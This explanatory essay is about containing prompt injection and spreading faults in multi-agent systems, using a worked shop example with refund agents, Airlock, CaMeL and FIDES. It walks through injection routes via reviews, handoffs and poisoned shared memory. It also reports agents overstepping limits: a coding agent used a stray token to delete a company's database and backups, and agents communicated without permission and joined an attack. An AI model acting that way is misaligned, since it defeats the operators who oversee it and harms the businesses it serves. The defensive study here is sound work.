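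One test system was a shopping agent that used product reviews, which anyone could write. The reading agent gave each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The buying agent saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. In another test, an agent that repaired software received the type of bug and the relevant files and line numbers, but never read the bug report. This design reduced the success rate of injection attacks to zero.

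The shop's triage agent could pass on only the type of request, one of the customer's own order numbers, and whether she reports damage. Its message would have no field for a claim that the shop has already approved a refund, so the planted line would not reach the next agent. An attacker could still get the triage agent to report damage to an intact kettle. Jacob and colleagues don't consider attacks that use this kind of false information, so the refunds agent would still need to check the courier's record.

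Adding required fields to a handoff restricts what passes between agents only if the free text is also removed. OpenAI's library can require a model to fill in certain fields when it calls a handoff, but the next agent still reads the whole conversation history unless a filter removes it. The fields must also be narrow, because a required field offers little protection if it accepts any text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed choices, schemas and required field names, but cautions that structured outputs and isolation do not fully remove the risk. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that an attacker can hide instructions in the metadata of a correctly formatted message.

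Fields also exclude useful information that the developer didn't foresee. If a customer writes that her kettle gave her an electric shock, the refunds agent might learn only that it was damaged. The shop could add an "other" option that sends the case to a person. Conditions on payment need a field too. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) compares handoff formats, including one with separate fields for facts, for markers that limit their use, and for local context.

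### An approved handoff graph

Most handoff frameworks let the developer list the permitted transfers, and the list can depend on the case. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend leaving sensitive agents out of the available choices when the context doesn't call for them. They propose this for systems with a supervisor, but OpenAI's library allows something similar in a swarm, where a function can turn a handoff on or off during a run. The shop could enable transfers to refunds only when its database shows a recent order by the customer. Someone without a recent order then couldn't get a case transferred to the refunds agent, whatever they wrote.

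The customer with the broken kettle has an order, so her case would get through, along with the planted line. A poisoned message on an approved route can look like normal traffic. This may be why the monitor in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* did much better against attacks on the orchestrator's routing than against injection between agents.

A developer who wants to keep a fault in the records agent from reaching the refunds agent must also close indirect routes, such as the one through the orders agent, and keep the two agents from reading the same conversation.

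### Checking each transfer

A fixed graph either always allows a particular transfer or never does. A check on control flow can also depend on what has happened so far. For example, it could allow a transfer to refunds only after a successful order look-up in the same run, and only if the shop hasn't already refunded that order.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts control-flow integrity from conventional software security. An agent system has this property if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Wibowo and Polyzos suggest having a separate program check a supervisor's routing decision against the permitted flows before the decision takes effect. In a swarm, that check would belong at the line of code that switches agents.

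The conditions must not depend on what the agents report. If the rule allows a transfer "once the orders agent confirms approval", the orders agent can satisfy it by repeating the planted line. The shop should check its database for the approval instead. This check can stop a transfer that skips a required step, but it can't stop the refunds agent from acting on a false message that arrives after the required steps are complete.

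### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data by its source and sensitivity, and keeps those labels as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which marks data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Before a sensitive tool runs, a program checks the labels and blocks the call if the decision to make it depended on untrusted data.

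In the simplest version, one untrusted item affects everything the model does afterward, so a customer's message would block her own refund, as it could under SEAgent. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The planning model sees the variable's name and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. To learn something about the contents, it can ask a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a set form, such as yes or no. Because such an answer carries very little information, the developer can allow it to influence a sensitive action.

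Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without the restriction on the form of answers. Against the undefended agent, 152 injections succeeded, and none did when the label checks were on. The table shows how many tasks each version completed without attacks.

| Tasks | No checks | Label checks only | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
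| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A stronger model can recover some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The checks are meant to prevent this, so a better model wouldn't help there.

For the shop, FIDES could have the separate model choose the customer's order from a list and identify whether she wants a refund. The refund amount would come from the order database. Her new address could go straight into the records tool as a variable, without the planning model reading it.

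Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), it hides untrusted results by default but treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a tool, planted text could therefore get through.

### Plans written before the data arrives

According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL also keeps untrusted data in variables but restricts the agent further. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a complete program for the task before seeing any data. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. That text can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

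Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. They asked a supervisor agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The supervisor got the data from a database agent and sent a request containing the summary to a notification agent. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary, and the notification agent treated it as part of its user's request, so it planned an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent followed its own rules, but the planted text became trusted when it passed between agents.

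They also prove that this problem arises in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, if users can ask an agent to use the result of one tool in a call to another. Some request will then lead an agent to put untrusted data into another agent's instructions, and the receiving agent will base its plan on those instructions.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately between agents. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions but can't see the data, and the program rejects any instructions that depend on a tool's output. Across five models, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so the test provides little evidence of how much multi-CaMeL would help the strongest models against better attacks. The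 current program can also miss some dependencies, such as when untrusted data determines whether a variable changes.

On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures on the two benchmarks occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing the data, and sometimes the need for another step became clear only later.

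A swarm is most useful in that situation. CaMeL in effect writes a new workflow for each request, so the agents no longer choose the order of steps as they go. Multi-CaMeL covers only hierarchies, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave peer-to-peer systems for future work. In a swarm, there may be no parent agent whose instructions count as trusted, and control can return to an agent that has already read untrusted text. SafeFlow may be easier to adapt to peers. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, it tracks risk labels across a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agent states.

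### Isolated groups and shared memory

A developer can also divide the agents into groups and limit what the groups can send each other. Wibowo and Polyzos say that isolated sub-teams keep local failures from destabilizing a whole hierarchy. In the shop, one group could read customers' messages while another looked up orders, paid refunds and changed records. A gateway program would pass only approved fields between the groups. Agents in the second group could still hand over to one another freely and share their full history.

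Jing and colleagues describe a boundary of this kind as a contract that sets the trust, authority, capabilities and stored data that may pass through it. They distinguish five boundaries where isolation can fail:

- between the user and the agent
- between the agent and its tools
- between a decision and its execution
- between one agent and another
- between the system and its environment

A handoff graph covers only part of the fourth boundary, because agents can also influence one another through shared memory. Suppose the customer's new "address" includes an instruction to approve her next refund. The records agent saves it without reading it, as FIDES intends. A week later, the records agent looks up her details for another case and passes them to the refunds agent, which mistakes the instruction for the shop's own data. The attack has bypassed the gateway without any forbidden handoff.

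Jing and colleagues cite research on Trojan Hippo, an attack that uses poisoned memory to steal data later. They suggest that dividing up memory may provide more lasting protection than general prompt filtering. The shop could give each group its own store, or keep the "untrusted" label on the address after saving it. It should also reject addresses that don't fit a valid format. Separate stores would be safer, but the agents would have to pass on information they could previously look up.

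### Cutting a suspect agent's links

The restrictions described so far apply before anyone knows which agent is faulty. G-Safeguard instead monitors the interaction graph for unusual patterns of spread while the system is running, and cuts the links of agents it flags as suspect so that their messages no longer reach the others.

This method suits a large group in which other agents can take over the work. The shop has only one orders agent, so cutting its links would also block the approved route to refunds. The $900 can leave the shop after two handoffs, which may be too soon to detect a pattern. Cutting a link also leaves the agent's earlier messages in a shared conversation, so the program would have to filter those separately.

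### When the shop becomes a fixed workflow

Each new restriction on handoffs leaves fewer possible routes. Suppose every case starts with triage and then goes to at least one of the four specialists, reaching each at most once. Each row below adds a rule to those above it.

| Rule | Possible routes | Can the order vary? | Can a fault in records reach refunds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent may hand over to any other | 64 | Yes | Yes, directly |
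| Only orders may hand over to refunds | 26 | Yes | Yes, through orders |
| Email may not hand over to anyone | 15 | Yes, for records | Yes, through orders |
| Records may not hand over to orders | 11 | No | No |
| Every case goes through all four specialists | 1 | No | No |

The shop becomes a fixed workflow once it has 11 routes left. The agents can still decide which steps to skip, but they always do the rest in the same order: orders, refunds, records, email.

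The rule that fixes the order also prevents a fault in records from reaching refunds through handoffs. If two agents can appear in either order, each has a route to the other, and a fault can follow either route. A system therefore can't leave the order open and also guarantee that faults travel in only one direction.

The shop can restrict handoffs enough to gain some protection without turning the graph into a workflow with a fixed order. With 15 routes, refunds always come right after an order look-up and email always comes last. The records agent can still act before or after the orders agent, so a customer who asks for a refund while changing her address can get both.

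The shop can keep all 15 routes and restrict the content of messages instead. If triage passes on only the approved fields and the program removes the original message, the planted line won't reach the refunds agent through a handoff. The agents can still hand off work in the same orders as before, but they are more limited in what they can tell one another.

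## Can a spreading failure be stopped without stopping everything?

Developers can stop a spreading failure while healthy work continues if the system records what each agent has read and a program outside the agents can block their actions. A research system named Airlock did this in tests, usually within a second of the alert. It can't reverse actions that have already happened, and it relies on a separate detector to identify many faults.

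### When stopping the faulty agent is too late

The smart-home service in *Airlock* has three agents. A planner supplies the device schedule at startup, and an assistant answers users' questions and operates a desk lamp. An automation agent controls two other devices every five seconds without reading the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule. After the assistant read that entry, the error stayed in its conversation memory and tainted everything the assistant did afterward.

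In one set of tests, the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then, in a typical run, 15 of the service's 81 tasks were tainted and seven bad lamp commands had run. Another 13 could still be prevented, and the first of these was due to run 7.6 seconds later. Clearing the queue of pending commands would have done almost nothing, because the agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert came.

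The table shows what happened after this late alert, averaged over five runs for each response.

| Response | Bad lamp commands | Tainted answers | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's links | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the affected team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
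| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output had no effect because the assistant already had the schedule in memory. Cutting the planner's future links, as G-Safeguard does with suspect agents, prevented only two of the 13 commands. Blocking every device protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent, which had never received the error.

Airlock's full quarantine did no better here than stopping the team, since both shut down the assistant and left the automation running. Tracing the data matters more when faults cross team boundaries. In a larger set of workflows with seven agents each, stopping the faulty agent's team prevented all further bad actions in 15 of 54 runs, while Airlock did so in all 54.

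When the alert came early, the simplest response worked best. Rejecting the schedule before the assistant read it worked in all five runs and kept all 45 answers correct. Each of Airlock's two methods blocked that first read in only one run of five, and they averaged nine correct answers. If the shop notices a wrong order record before any agent has read it, the shop should just withdraw the record.

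### Following the bad data

Airlock runs on top of EdgeCitadel, software that places a control program on every computer where agents work. The agents don't hold the credentials for devices or other services. They send requests to the control program, which checks their permissions, logs each request and carries it out. Permissions follow the attenuation rule, so they form a tree and narrow with each assignment.

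The tree limits authority but doesn't show influence, so the control programs also keep a provenance record of which agent read which message or file. The record links successive turns of a conversation too, because the later turn can draw on memory from the earlier one. When an alert identifies a bad output, Airlock follows the record forward with a simple rule:

```
x is tainted if x is the bad output,
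             or x used something that was already tainted
```

An agent that read a file before an error entered it is unaffected by that error. If the orders agent looked up a price at 10:00 and someone corrupted the record at 10:05, the 10:00 price is still safe to use. When an alert reports only a symptom, such as a lamp that came on at the wrong time, Airlock first traces it back to a short list of possible causes.

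The control program can track which inputs an agent received but not which ones it relied on, so Airlock assumes the agent used all of them unless the agent declares otherwise. This is cautious, but it would make the trace fairly imprecise in the shop. If every agent reads the whole conversation, Airlock would treat every agent that handles the case after a bad message as affected, and it could do little more than stop that case. It could still leave other customers' cases running, provided the agents don't share notes between cases.

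By default, Airlock imposes a full quarantine, which requires no further calculation. It pauses every tainted task, blocks the task's outgoing actions and holds any messages or files derived from the bad data.

### Finding the minimum cut

Quarantine also stops tainted agents from doing harmless work. The alternative is to let them continue but close every route from tainted work to a protected action, such as a payment. Airlock draws a graph of the tasks in progress and what each could do next. It scores each available switch by the healthy work it would interrupt, then looks for the set with the lowest total score that closes every route.

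A switch counts only if it can act in time:

```
now + 0.05 seconds + the switch's delay
    < earliest moment the bad data could pass
```

Suppose the shop runs its agents in parallel, and the orders agent has just read a wrong price. It is about to send the price to two other agents:

```
                   +-- B --> refunds agent -- C --> payment
orders agent (A) --+
                   +-- D --> email agent ---- E --> email
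```

The letters mark the switches the shop could use. The costs and times are invented for the example.

| Switch | Healthy cases delayed | Takes effect in | Bad data could pass in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pause the orders agent | 6 | 0.4 s | 1 s |
| B: hold its messages to refunds | 3 | 0.4 s | 1 s |
| C: block payments by the refunds agent | 1 | 2.3 s | 2 s |
| D: hold its messages to email | 2 | 0.4 s | 1 s |
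| E: block emails by the email agent | 3 | 0.4 s | 3 s |

Closing both routes takes either A alone or one switch from each branch. Airlock excludes C because it would take effect after the payment had gone out, even though C and D together would delay only three cases. Of the remaining pairs, B and D delay the fewest cases, five, compared with six for pausing the orders agent.

Finding the least disruptive set of switches is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes easy when the switches on each agent are nested, as when pausing an agent also blocks its outgoing actions, and blocking those includes withdrawing any single permission. Airlock checks for this structure and, if it is present, solves the problem with a standard network-flow algorithm in well under a millisecond.

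The agents keep working while the switches take effect, so new routes may open. Airlock therefore starts with temporary holds that can be wider than the final cut. It waits until every affected computer has confirmed its switches and sent its log, updates the trace, and only then releases the holds it doesn't need. *Airlock* proves that, under its assumptions, no tainted action can reach a protected target after that point. The proof doesn't cover actions between the alert and that point, a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests.

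Airlock assumed that a control command would take 0.4 seconds to arrive, but commands to the busiest site took up to 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile. That is fast enough to stop a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds, but it could be too slow to stop a payment. With an added four-second delay, the cut that took deadlines into account let no bad action through, while a version that ignored deadlines failed in one of 12 runs. Taking deadlines into account makes sense, but this test is weak evidence of how much it helps.

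### How much healthy work survived

The evaluation consisted of 1,832 runs on a test system, 24,266 simulated runs and 161 runs of a physical smart home with language models. In the controlled comparisons, scripted workers followed identical plans and the researchers triggered the alerts themselves. These comparisons therefore test containment well, but they don't show whether anyone would have noticed the fault.

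The table compares Airlock with the controls built into LangGraph and A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. "Work kept" is the median share of at-risk healthy work that finished without being redone.

| Control | Runs with no bad action after the alert | Work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, block its output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
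| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | Not given |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The native controls either let bad actions through or lost most of the healthy work. On matched runs, the minimum cut kept 68 percentage points more work than LangGraph's block-and-resume, 82 more than its checkpoints and 96 more than canceling the run.

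The case for the minimum cut over the simpler quarantine is weaker. On matched runs, the average difference was only 2.9 points and could easily have been chance, although the medians were 100% for the cut and 83% for quarantine. The cut was clearly better only when the fault was spreading as fast as the test allowed. In that case it kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54%. The cut also needed about twice as many control messages, so quarantine seems a sensible default.

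In the physical smart home, agents running on six combinations of models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The researchers corrupted a booking as one agent read it, and that agent accepted the false booking every time. Without containment, Gemma 4 and three frontier models carried out 75 wrong actions in 20 runs. With either of Airlock's methods, no model carried out a wrong action after the alert.

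When the false booking reached the planner at the top, quarantine stopped the user assistant from answering at all. The minimum cut let it keep answering, and it got five of six questions right, missing only the one about the affected room. In the three-agent service, the cut also kept the assistant answering, but none of its answers after the late alert was correct. Whether it's worth keeping an agent running depends on how much of its output uses the bad data. If the shop's email agent is telling customers the wrong refund amount, it's better to stop it.

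### What Airlock depends on

Airlock can't act until it receives an alert. EdgeCitadel can raise some alerts itself, and its detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit. A false schedule breaks neither limit, so another monitor or a person has to notice it. The same is true of a planted approval for a $900 refund if the refunds agent is allowed to pay that much.

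Every message and protected action must also pass through the control programs. If two agents share a folder that EdgeCitadel doesn't monitor, bad data can move between them without appearing in the trace. *Airlock* assumes that faulty agents don't adapt to evade it. That is reasonable for stale data and simple injections, but less so for a capable agent trying to hide what it does.

Airlock blocks future actions but doesn't undo past ones, so the seven bad lamp commands aren't reversed, and the false schedule stays in the assistant's memory until someone repairs it.

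Size is a more immediate problem, because the central program that collects the logs begins to fall behind beyond roughly ten agents on three computers. In a test with 63 agents at 63 simulated sites, the logs arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and bad actions occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. Airlock detected that it hadn't contained the fault and released none of its holds early, but it would still be of little use in a swarm the size of Agensh.

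Airlock also adds a hierarchy, because agents can exchange data as peers but their permissions pass down a tree. If triage were at the top of the shop's tree, it would need the right to issue refunds to pass it on to another agent. The shop could instead put its own program at the top and have it start each agent, while the agents still choose who acts next. This would avoid giving triage more authority, but the experiments didn't test it.

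### Emergency stops

If an operator can't tell how far a fault has spread, stopping everything may be the only safe choice. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company built to do this on its own research computers. The system connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. It also stops the models if the system itself fails, so a crash can't leave them running with no way to stop them.

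The 35 seconds begin only once someone decides to intervene, and that decision can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a process in which the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both stages took the full 30 minutes, the halt would account for about 1% of the total delay.

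Even 35 seconds is long for some systems. The smart-home assistant handled about one lamp request every seven seconds, so it could issue around five bad commands in that time. A halt this slow is useful against an attack that unfolds over hours, but it would come too late to stop a single payment.

Stopping a model's output also may not stop a tool the model has already called. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested cancellation in several agent frameworks and found that it depended on details a developer could easily miss. In Python, cancellation stopped a tool written in one common style, but not the same tool running on a separate thread. In Node, a system for running JavaScript, even the version in the common style kept going. An operator could therefore press stop, see the run end and still have the refund go through. The paper's remedy is a gate outside the framework.

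### Revoked credentials and restored state

An operator can also withdraw the credentials that let agents act. This is more durable than canceling individual commands because it also blocks actions the agents haven't yet proposed. Airlock rechecks an agent's permission when a protected action takes effect, so a revocation blocks the action even if it was approved a few seconds earlier. Shared credentials work poorly in an emergency, however, because revoking one stops every agent that uses it.

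Revocation also fails if the agent can find another credential. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, that ran into a credential problem during a routine task in April 2026. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service. Revoking the agent's own credentials would not have disabled that token, and the backups offered no protection because the same token could delete them.

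Intact backups can also restore a fault if they contain it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a hypothetical company whose agents have saved a dormant malicious instruction in shared memory. Deleting the email that triggers the instruction leaves the instruction in memory, and restoring an old copy of that memory may bring it back. A cleaned agent can also pick it up again from one that still has it. Matsuoka found no public case of the complete scenario, though researchers have demonstrated its parts separately.

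A halt can fail if it leaves the conditions that caused the problem in place. *Airlock* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI halted experiments in which agents had been communicating without permission, but new agents had resumed communicating within two days. By its account, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved joined an attack on Hugging Face.

Restoring an earlier state also doesn't reverse what happened outside the system. When LangGraph returned to a checkpoint in the *Airlock* tests, it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. In the shop, that could mean a second $40 refund unless someone first checks the payment provider's own list of refunds. A provenance record would help with the rest of the repair by showing which customers' cases used the bad data.

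OpenAI's August account suggests a slower but safer way to resume. After the July incident, the company paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each job separately before letting it continue, and some needed changes first. For the shop, this would mean reopening order look-ups before refunds, and starting refunds with a low limit.

### How many agents can a person follow?

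Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that agents need a human in the loop and that this works only for a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks no person or group could keep track of everything a larger swarm is doing, so he wants large swarms outlawed.

Davenport cites no study for the figure of ten, and the number of agents is probably the wrong measure. The smart-home service had only three agents, yet when the alert came, the next bad command was less than eight seconds away. Few people could read the alert, find the cause and choose a response in that time. Ten agents that each submit one report a day would be easy to supervise.

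A supervisor is limited by how many decisions need a person and how much time is available for each. Someone who spends two minutes on each refund approval can handle about 210 in seven hours, whether the requests come from five agents or 500. The shop can reduce the number of decisions that need a person by letting a program approve small refunds that match the order record. The person then doesn't follow everything the agents do, and a harmful action that no rule sends for approval will get through.

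Davenport's objection is harder to answer when it comes to noticing problems nobody foresaw. He discusses a Google DeepMind paper that relies on agents to monitor one another and, by his account, admits that how to do this is an important unsolved problem. OpenAI already uses automated monitors for the first stages of its monitoring process and calls in staff for the most serious alerts. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models being watched. This lets a small staff oversee far more than ten agents, but they see only what the monitors flag.

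A ban on large swarms would reduce the number of agents that can fail together, but it wouldn't protect a shop that uses five agents. A limit on refunds and a stop control that also halts payments already in progress would help the shop more.
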